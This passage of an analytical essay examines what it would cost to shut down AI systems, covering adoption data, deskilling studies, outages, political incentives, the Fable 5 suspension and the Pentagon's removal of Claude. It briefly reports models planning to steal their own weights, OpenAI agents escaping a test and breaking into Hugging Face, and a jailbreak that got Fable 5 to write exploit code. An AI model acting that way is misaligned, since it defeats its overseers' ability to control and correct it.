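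If they are right, entrenchment is some way off, at least in the places where a shutdown would do the most damage. Several figures from 2026 support them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. In May, the share of firms using AI ranged from 39.7% in the information sector to about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 12% of respondents' organisations were scaling agents in their IT departments, but only 3% in manufacturing. 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same share as the year before. None of these surveys separates safety-critical work from the rest, so they test that part of the argument only loosely.

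The evidence for slow diffusion looks weaker than it did a year ago. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in late 2025 that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen to 11% on the old Census question, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. Other trackers had shown use levelling off. But the Census Bureau found renewed growth between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, though no significant change among smaller ones.

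Large firms are also adopting AI faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. If the share of them scaling agents kept rising by 13 percentage points a year, it would reach 100% in less than five years. Growth will presumably slow before then, and a firm can scale agents in one department without changing the rest. But Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, with much of the increase coming from existing customers. Some organisations are clearly going well beyond experiments, though the change is not as radical as the redesign of factories around electricity.

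AI is spreading slowly from firm to firm but quickly inside some firms that already use it. Averages across all firms are therefore a poor guide to the entrenchment point, because one electricity company that can't balance its grid without a model adds more to the shutdown cost than ten thousand shops that use a chatbot to write slogans.

The retraining, new procedures and liability negotiations that delay the adoption of AI will also delay its removal. A hospital that takes three years to build its work around a model will not be able to return that work to people in a week. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these obstacles slow adoption in safety-critical work, organisations there will reach the entrenchment point later, but those that pass it will find AI harder to remove.

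### What ties an organisation to a model

The simplest obstacle to removal is the lack of a substitute. Even where one exists, the user may not be able to choose it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 54% of AI-using owners relied on AI features inside other software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or the agents in QuickBooks accounting software. A bookkeeper who uses such an agent may not know which developer's model it runs on, and she has probably never asked whether the software company has a fallback. If the model stops working, she depends on that fallback.

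Organisations also fit their work to a particular model. Staff write instructions that suit it, connect it to databases and add checks for the mistakes it tends to make. A rival model that is just as good overall may still fail in this setting, because it makes different mistakes that the checks don't catch. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that workflows built around a model could break overnight if it became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be hit harder, because they can't afford to maintain several models. But few small firms use agents, according to the Goldman Sachs figures, so this kind of dependence is probably still shallow for most of them.

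Companies also become dependent on AI when they use coding agents to write their own software. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with such agents. If the agents stopped, the finished software would keep running, so the loss would be small at first. It would grow as bugs appeared, because the company might own code that nobody on its staff wrote or fully understands, with no supplier to call for repairs.

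In regulated work, a replacement may need fresh approval, which lengthens the time a suspect system stays in use. American medical device makers generally need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect safety, unless the agency has approved a plan for such changes in advance. Replacing the model inside a diagnostic device could easily be such a change. Defence and intelligence agencies have their own security approvals, which is one reason the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately.

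Many services also depend on a few providers. In their failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which one weakness brings down several services at once, from propagation, in which the failure of one service disrupts another. A firm that keeps a second developer's model in reserve is protected if the first developer fails, but it may still lose both models if they rely on the same data centre or network company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people for a few hours, so they could not switch from one to the other.

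The fallback may also be too small. If OpenAI stopped serving ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of people might turn to its rivals in one day, and those rivals own a limited number of chips. A customer's plan to switch can be sound and still fail when everyone has the same plan. Nobody has tested this with AI models at full scale, but the same kind of failure has happened inside ordinary computer networks, as Microsoft found in November 2026.

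### When people lose the skill

Trained people are the one fallback that does not depend on AI, but it fails if they forget how to do the work. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. The doctors then performed some examinations with the AI and some without it.

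The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The natural explanation is that doctors who had grown used to the AI's highlights searched less well without them.

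But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used the AI. That is also lower than their 28.4% rate without it a few months before, although trials usually find that such tools raise detection. The total number of examinations also grew, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. The doctors may have been busier, or the patients healthier. The study covered 19 experienced doctors over a short period, so it can't show whether trainees would fare worse or whether the skill comes back after a few weeks of practice.

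If the drop does reflect lost skill, it changes how a hospital should estimate what it would lose by turning the AI off. Detection would fall from 25.3% to 22.4%, and a manager who looked only at those two numbers would conclude that the AI was helping. She would be right for that day's decision, but the doctors' detection rate was higher than either figure before the AI arrived, so the AI's introduction would have caused part of the loss she would face by removing it.

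*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is a newer experiment on people who had not yet learned the skill. In it, 52 software developers worked on tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. The half with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the half without. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The study was small and covered a single session, but random assignment makes its comparison cleaner than the one in the Polish study. The result is also relevant to the worry about the intelligence agency, where new analysts never learned to do the work by hand.

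For now, most firms still employ people who could take over from AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of AI-using owners had not changed their workforce because of AI, and only 6% had cut it. A year ago, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce, and about half that share now report that it did. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%. Staff who remain can lose practice, as the endoscopists may have done, but refreshing an employee's skills is much quicker than hiring and training someone new.

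### Whether the decision to delegate can be reversed

An organisation nearly always keeps the right to cancel its AI contract. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this right matters less than whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". The conditions they list for intervention include being able to find the process causing trouble, observe it and isolate it while essential functions continue.

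Many organisations would struggle with the isolation step before they faced the cost. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. It had predicted 60%, according to ITPro. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and an untested method may still work. But an organisation that has never stopped its agents doesn't know how long its staff would need to take over the agents' work, so it can only guess what a shutdown would cost.

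An organisation can test directly how hard a model is to remove by turning it off for a day, with staff standing by, and recording which functions stop and how long the fallbacks take. It can then try a week, because a department can get through one day by postponing work. If the fallback is another AI model, the drill tests only whether the organisation can end one contract. To find out whether it could cope without any frontier model, the organisation would have to turn off the backup model as well.

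Few firms will choose to do this often. Outages do it for them, at random and without warning.

### What outages show about dependence

AI services have already failed for hours at a time. On 10 June 2025 a fault disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours, and in the Cloudflare failure that November most traffic returned after about three hours. Most users were only inconvenienced, since they could do something else until the services returned. That fits the evidence that people did not yet depend heavily on AI in 2025, but it is weak evidence about a lasting shutdown, because everyone expected the services to return and few had reason to start moving their work elsewhere.

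An outage can make a shutdown look less or more damaging than it would be. An outage comes without notice, whereas an overseer might give customers a week to prepare for a shutdown. But an outage ends before people run out of supplies, patience and room to postpone deadlines. The loss per hour in a ten-hour outage is therefore a poor estimate of the loss per hour in a ten-week shutdown, which could be far higher in a hospital and lower in an office that had found another tool by the second week.

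The outages of November 2026 were much more serious and led to much speculation about AI. On 12 November Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world. STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026) puts the disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. On 16 November a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase slowed payments.

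Investigators have found different technical causes. In a preliminary report described in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, Microsoft traced its failure to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. A routine transfer of traffic overloaded some servers while about 14% of capacity was already unavailable. As those servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones and overloaded them too, until more than 80% had failed. A fallback can fail this way when too many users reach it at once. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved.

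The FAA traced its trouble to old telecommunications equipment that became unstable under a flood of connection attempts. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the sites involved. FAA head Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of any AI-related cause, though investigators had not yet established the root cause. Chase blamed a bug in its on-site hardware systems, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?*. Giella (2026) reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said officials had concluded the outages were not a cyberattack or a coordinated operation by another country.

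AI may still have contributed indirectly. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, cites specialists who think that AI models are finding software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, and that the rushed fixes cause more accidents. This could well be true in general, but nobody has shown that it explains these outages. Microsoft attributed its defect to an earlier upgrade of network capacity, not to an urgent security fix.

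Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, went down with the email, and the fault also broke connections that feed data to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). But nobody can separate the cost of losing Copilot from the cost of losing email, so we can't use these outages to estimate what shutting down AI would cost.

These outages are more useful as examples of deep dependence. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's failure disrupted hospitals, public transport and universities in Canada, federal police in Australia and government systems in Japan, among others. In October, a power fault at a single Google data centre in London had interrupted card payments across Europe for customers of Revolut, a financial app. The FAA's four-hour stop led to about 12,500 cancelled flights that day, and Transportation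 Secretary Sean Duffy put the economic loss in the billions of dollars. No known failure of an AI service has caused disruption on this scale. But email was also once an optional convenience, and firms are now connecting AI to the same systems.

The FAA case also shows that a high cost does not always prevent a shutdown. The agency's equipment failed, but officials chose to stop the flights as a precaution because controllers were receiving unreliable information. They accepted an enormous loss within hours. The danger was obvious, since aircraft might collide, and officials could expect to lift the order the same day. Everyone also knew the procedure, because controllers routinely use smaller ground stops. The director of the intelligence agency, by contrast, had only a hint of danger, faced a year of disruption and had never practised for it. An overseer of AI might tolerate a costly shutdown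 much more readily if it had been made as brief and familiar as a ground stop.

### Estimating one deployment's shutdown cost

National figures can't tell an overseer what stopping a particular system would cost. She could get a rough estimate by asking these questions about each deployment:

1. Which functions use the model, including through software bought from other companies?
2. What could take over each function if one version stopped, if one developer's models stopped, and if all frontier models stopped?
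3. How many hours would the fallback need before it could handle the full workload? A time from a drill is better than a manager's estimate.
4. What would each hour without the function cost, counting losses to customers and patients as well as to the organisation? Does the hundredth hour cost more than the first?
5. How much worse or more expensive is the fallback once it is running?
6. Which functions have no fallback at all?
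7. Do any of the fallbacks depend on the same provider, data centre or pool of temporary staff?

For each function, she multiplies the loss per hour by the hours until the fallback works, then adds any extra cost of using the fallback for the rest of the shutdown. If there is no fallback, she counts the loss for the whole shutdown. Risks to life need a separate line because a total in dollars can hide them.

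A hypothetical insurer uses one developer's models in a chatbot that answers customers, a system that sorts incoming claims, and another that prices complicated commercial policies. The insurer faces a shutdown of those models for 30 days, or 720 hours. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that each fallback works as well as the model once it starts.

| Function | Monthly AI bill | Loss per hour | Hours lost if one developer stops | Cost | Hours lost if all frontier models stop | Cost |
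|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | $30,000 | $2,000 | 4 | $8,000 | 240 | $480,000 |
| Sorting claims | $8,000 | $5,000 | 240 | $1,200,000 | 720 | $3,600,000 |
| Pricing policies | $2,000 | $3,000 | 720 | $2,160,000 | 720 | $2,160,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | | | $3,368,000 | | $6,240,000 |

If just this developer's models stop, the insurer can move its chatbot to a rival's model in an afternoon. Moving claims sorting takes ten days, because staff have to rewrite the instructions and test them against old claims. Nobody can price the commercial policies, since the rival's model isn't approved for it and the underwriters who used to do it have left. If all frontier models stop, the insurer needs ten days to hire temporary staff for the phones and can't restore claims sorting within the month.

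Spending on an AI system can overstate or understate the cost of losing it. The chatbot accounts for three-quarters of the spending, but losing it costs only $8,000 when a rival is available. The pricing system costs $2,000 a month to run, but losing it costs more than $2 million.

The cost to a country differs from the sum of such totals across firms. If one insurer can't price policies, its customers can go to another, so the country loses less than the insurer does. But if all insurers stop at once, customers have nowhere to go, and builders who can't get cover may have to stop work too. An overseer deciding about all frontier models would have to count those knock-on losses, which no single firm sees.

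Preparation could reduce the estimated loss from pricing. If the insurer keeps two underwriters who price some policies by hand every week, and a drill shows that they could take over the rest within 48 hours, that loss falls from $2.16 million to $144,000, whether one developer stops or all of them do.

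## Why companies and governments may keep a dangerous system running

A shutdown can benefit society overall and still be a bad choice for the people with the power to order it. An insurer can make a shutdown less disruptive to its own business by keeping two underwriters practiced at working without AI, but it doesn't decide whether a developer withdraws a model or a government halts all of them. The people who make those decisions have to consider revenue, rivals, shareholders and voters.

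### Losses that fall on someone in particular

Suppose a shutdown would cost $100 billion and avert $200 billion of expected harm. The cost falls on 200 firms, which lose $500 million each, while the benefit is spread across 330 million people, at about $600 each. Every firm knows what it would lose and could sensibly spend millions to prevent the shutdown. Each citizen has little at stake, can't tell whether the harm would have happened, and gets the same protection whether or not she writes to her representative. If the shutdown works, no disaster follows, and the firms can say there was no danger. Economists use the same argument to explain why small industries win tariffs that cost everyone else more than the industries gain.

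US legislative procedure also helps the firms. A federal bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and survive any presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a determined opponent can therefore block or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it.

A developer deciding alone also has to consider its competitors. If it withdraws its best model for three months, customers will move to another company's model, and some won't come back. When a good substitute exists, customers can switch in an afternoon, so the developer's loss can be largest when society's is small. A halt covering every developer would remove the risk of losing customers to a competitor, but it would also leave those customers without a substitute.

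That may be why developers who want to slow down ask others to slow down too. Agreements between competitors can break competition law, and OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, telling AI executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. They don't need permission, but that doesn't make stopping alone any less expensive. Sacks also suggested a selfish motive for slowing down: developers could face enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability does push a developer towards a shutdown, but damages beyond what it could pay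 add no further incentive.

### Rival governments

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that government officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, they note, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last. Militaries want some of the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and if neither side could verify compliance, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

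American politicians use the argument about rivals. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States, and Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But neither man said he would accept a one in ten chance of disaster. Trump called the warnings exaggerated, so he seems to think the risk is small, not that a large risk is worth taking. Better evidence of the danger could do much more to persuade someone who doubts it than someone who already believes in it but fears China more.

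### Investors, public budgets and attached users

Share prices on 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, gave a rough measure of how exposed investors are to AI. By early afternoon the Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, had fallen 5% and the broader S&P 500 had fallen 3.7%, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*. The chipmaker AMD was down 14.6%. Commentators thought investors feared that the Democrats' victories would slow data centre construction. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, put the loss at $3 trillion.

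This sell-off followed a threat to future construction, so an official considering an order to switch off running models could reasonably expect a larger one. The fall in share prices would not itself be a cost of the shutdown, since much of it would reflect lower expectations of future profit, and buyers can change their minds a week later. But people who had never used AI would share the loss if they had savings in an ordinary index fund.

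Public budgets might create a similar dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that if AI systems come to do much of the work, governments will draw more of their tax revenue from AI profits and less from their citizens' labour. It compares this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. A finance ministry that relied on AI profits for revenue would have a reason to oppose a shutdown. No large economy is close to this yet. According to the paper, labour has received about 60% of US national output for more than a century.

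Users' attachment to particular models is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies already sell AI romantic partners and that a growing number of people describe frontier models as close friends. They attribute the appeal to AI's unlimited supply of patience and affection, which are scarce from other people. They don't count these users or test how strongly users would object to losing a model. If the attachment is common, it would matter most for the smallest shutdowns, such as replacing one version with the next, which a company hardly notices.

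### How these pressures could feed one another

The pressures described so far could act separately. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures would strengthen one another until people permanently lost influence over the economy, culture and government, a process they call gradual disempowerment. In their account, these institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. We rarely notice the second reason because every society so far has needed people in these roles.

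AI could weaken people's control over companies and governments. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind firms that delegate to AI, so more of them delegate. People stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, so fewer people can do them and automation becomes more necessary. AI companies then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Governments that no longer need their citizens' labour have less reason to listen to them, and can use AI to watch them and shape what they believe.

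These institutions can restrain one another, since governments regulate markets and voters remove governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can carry harmful influence, as when the tobacco industry spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes. Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the market but makes them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

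In this account, each AI system may do exactly what its owner wants. There may then be no faulty model to switch off and no incident to justify a shutdown, while the cost of shutting down keeps rising. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an "erosion of control" begins when managers who won't let AI guide their decisions lose to competitors who will. Operations run by AI then move too fast for people, so keeping up requires more AI. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and removing AI from essential services would risk their collapse. Armies can't give up AI either, because an army without it would lose to one that had it.

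A small example of that last step came in 2026. After a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its Claude models, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them at once but gave the Pentagon six months, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026).

Both works rely mainly on reasoning and historical comparison. Evidence from elsewhere supports some of the steps better than others.

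| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Firms that avoid AI lose to firms that use it | Weak. Most executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity |
| Using AI creates a need for more AI | Indirect. Anthropic's existing customers are spending far more than before, but they may simply have found it useful |
| People lose the skills to take over | Suggestive. One observational study of doctors, and one small experiment on learning to program |
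| Armed forces cannot give AI up | One case, in which the Pentagon got longer than other agencies to replace a single developer's models |
| AI companies turn wealth into political influence | Rising spending, with mixed results in the 2026 elections |
| Governments come to live on AI profits | A comparison with oil states |
| Attached users resist withdrawals | Observations of attachment, without counts |

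Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. If either rose quickly while the public's influence on policy shrank, the evidence for their argument would be much stronger than it is now.

### Whether companies explain warnings away

An overseer who doesn't want to stop a system can also persuade herself that the evidence is weak. Yudkowsky and Soares claim on the If Anyone Builds It website that AI companies do this. When companies saw models planning "with some regularity" to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model), they kept the models online and said that the AI was too incompetent to succeed, or that it had behaved this way only because the test was contrived.

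The webpage names no company, model or date, and refers readers to the book's online resources for the warning signs. Either excuse could be true, since a plan to steal weights is less alarming from a model that can't carry it out, and a strange test can produce strange behaviour. But incompetence is a temporary defence, and if it is the only thing preventing an escape, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the danger arrives with the next improvement that surprises a company. A company could answer them by stating before a test which result would make it stop.

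Some events of 2026 are evidence against the claim. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae, OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident and called it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work that summer. These companies do sometimes act on warnings, at least when the damage reaches another organisation's systems.

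### What AI companies spend on politics

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent 61% more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. POGO puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae added up the three companies' own filings and got $5.79 million, a gap it attributes to different accounting methods. The growth figure is therefore probably more reliable than the total.

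Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, roughly its usual amount, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. That was about two cents for every $100 of Anthropic's revenue in those six months, so the company could afford to spend far more if it ever needed to fight a shutdown order.

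Lobbying figures show how much companies lobby, but not whether they want more oversight or less. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more. OpenAI discussed safety supervision and cybersecurity tests with officials, and Anthropic lobbied on many topics, including export controls and a bill about who pays for data centres' electricity. None of this is evidence that either company was lobbying to keep a dangerous model running.

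Election spending also came from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose backers include Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. That contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told POGO, which was that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. But NDTV Profit describes both groups as unabashed promoters of AI, so neither is likely to have paid to elect people who wanted to switch off frontier models.

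The spending had less effect than one might expect. When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and two races were still open, but many of the candidates held safe seats. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked only at competitive races, counting cryptocurrency and AI groups together, and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the 12 races called by the morning after the election. Public First spent $15 million backing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, but he lost his primary in June.

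Politicians can also accept donors' help and then disagree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

### Calls to slow down

Some of the strongest pressure for restraint has come from inside the industry. AI company employees argued for it in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future because OpenAI staff objected so strongly to the group's campaign against Bores. Skilled employees are hard to replace, which gives them leverage that the general public doesn't have.

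On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that criminals could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He called for international cooperation and for outside evaluators inside AI companies to track safety practices and report incidents. He said Anthropic would act without waiting for the others.

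Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with his concerns the same day. Altman also said safety worries would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027. Anthropic, which has filed for its own listing, may soon have many more shareholders with a reason to dislike a pause.

Executives have spoken up despite competition, but speaking up costs a company less than withdrawing a product. Outside evaluators don't reduce revenue. They are useful mainly because they could give overseers better evidence than a technician's hints.

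Two days after the essay, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). In April he had sounded more cautious, saying there "should be" a kill switch for AI. *Donald Trump flags AI risks, says a ‘kill switch’ should exist* (Arora, 2026) reported that an interviewer had raised the idea and Trump had agreed, though Financial Express presented it as his proposal. He didn't say who would control the switch or when they would use it.

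Trump seems willing to stop a company himself but unwilling to accept rules that would require him to, which would reconcile the two positions. In September he also claimed to have "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies already, and said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. Without such rules, a developer has to guess what he will do, and he would be deciding while the stock market was falling and the company's customers were calling him.

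On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Outside auditors might find a fault that a company would prefer not to find, but the company would still decide whether to keep the system running.

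### What voters want

Voters were more worried about AI. In NBC's exit poll for the 3 November midterms, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and local voters backed the side opposing data centre development in 40 of 41 ballot contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their own area.

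It is less clear how much AI affected the result. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% chose AI as what drove their vote. The gap probably comes from the questions, since someone can feel strongly about a data centre and still pick the price of food from a pollster's list of issues. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also points to living costs, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party.

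Opposing a data centre is different from wanting to switch off AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,000 adults in August, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher water and electricity bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Many of these people would be satisfied with a clean, quiet data centre in another state, and could keep using the models it runs.

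A moratorium on building data centres might slow the growth of dependence on AI by making it scarcer or more expensive, which could make a later shutdown easier. But it could also make a shutdown harder by leaving less spare capacity for a rival's models to take over if one developer had to stop.

Still, public pressure changed what some politicians said. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new data centre permits, though the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going through. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called it a pause "in name only" and promised a real moratorium.

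### Whether political will is rising or falling

Support for restrictions on AI rose as use grew, whereas it should have fallen if dependence were already weakening the will to restrain AI. ChatGPT kept gaining users through 2026 while, as NDTV Profit reports, Americans' concerns about AI grew. This is weak evidence about deep dependence, though, because most people could still manage without AI, and the voters who opposed data centres may not be the people who rely on it most.

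Political opinion on restraining AI seems to be splitting. Voters, the incoming Congress and some of the people who build the models want more restraint. The president doesn't want rules that bind him, and before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. It was a poor sign when the Senate blocked a Republican's bill in September that would have required AI developers to install a shutdown mechanism, according to Giella.

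Support also depends on what people would have to give up. Restrictions on new construction are popular, and voters who back them lose no service they already use. The surveys give much less reason to expect support for stopping a model that people need for work. Most AI-using small businesses in the US Chamber of Commerce survey thought that even limited access would hurt them. A better test would be to ask regular users whether they would accept a month without any frontier model, given a stated chance that the models were dangerous, and to repeat the question every year as their dependence grew.

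## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn or paused

Surveys measure only what people say they would give up. Since August 2025, companies and governments have withdrawn or paused several AI systems, and each time somebody bore the loss. Their reasons ranged from fear of hacking to a contract dispute, so only some of the cases show how overseers respond to danger. But all of them help show how willing overseers are to stop a system when doing so causes losses.

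### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to far fewer customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, as The Tech Portal explains, so it disabled both models for everyone.

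The government used its export control powers, and The National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Officials ordered a partial ban, but the result was a complete one. They may not have meant to cut off American users, but they left the order in place for nearly three weeks after those users lost access.

The evidence of danger was thin. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 find software flaws and in one case write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it published its statement.

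Anthropic obeyed, but it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that holding every company to that standard would essentially stop the release of new models, because probably no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

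The number of users is the weaker part of this objection. A model that has been on sale for three days may have an enormous number of users, but few of them can depend on it yet. No hospital had reorganized its work around Fable 5, and no insurer had laid off underwriters because of it. Wide use can also be a reason to act faster, since a flaw that helps hackers does more harm when more people can reach it. Anthropic's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. A government that withdraws models on such slight evidence will withdraw many harmless ones, and researchers may hesitate to report the next jailbreak.

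Customers who had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find every tool that called it and redirect the requests. The National Law Review warned that some would also need to check their contracts, data rules and sector regulations before switching. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, stayed available throughout. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not quantify it. The company could not sell Fable 5 for the last 18 days of June and presumably earned less as a result, but its second-quarter revenue was still more than double the first quarter's.

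Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Anthropic had added a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, but had not changed the underlying model. The classifier blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of the company's tests and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations that work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

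US officials were nowhere near the entrenchment point for a single new version. They acted three days after launch, on evidence that the developer considered trivial. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the losses, which made the decision easier. Ordering the removal of a system that the government itself had relied on for years would be a harder test, and the Pentagon had begun something like it in March.

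### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military had used Claude since 2024. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given to an American firm.

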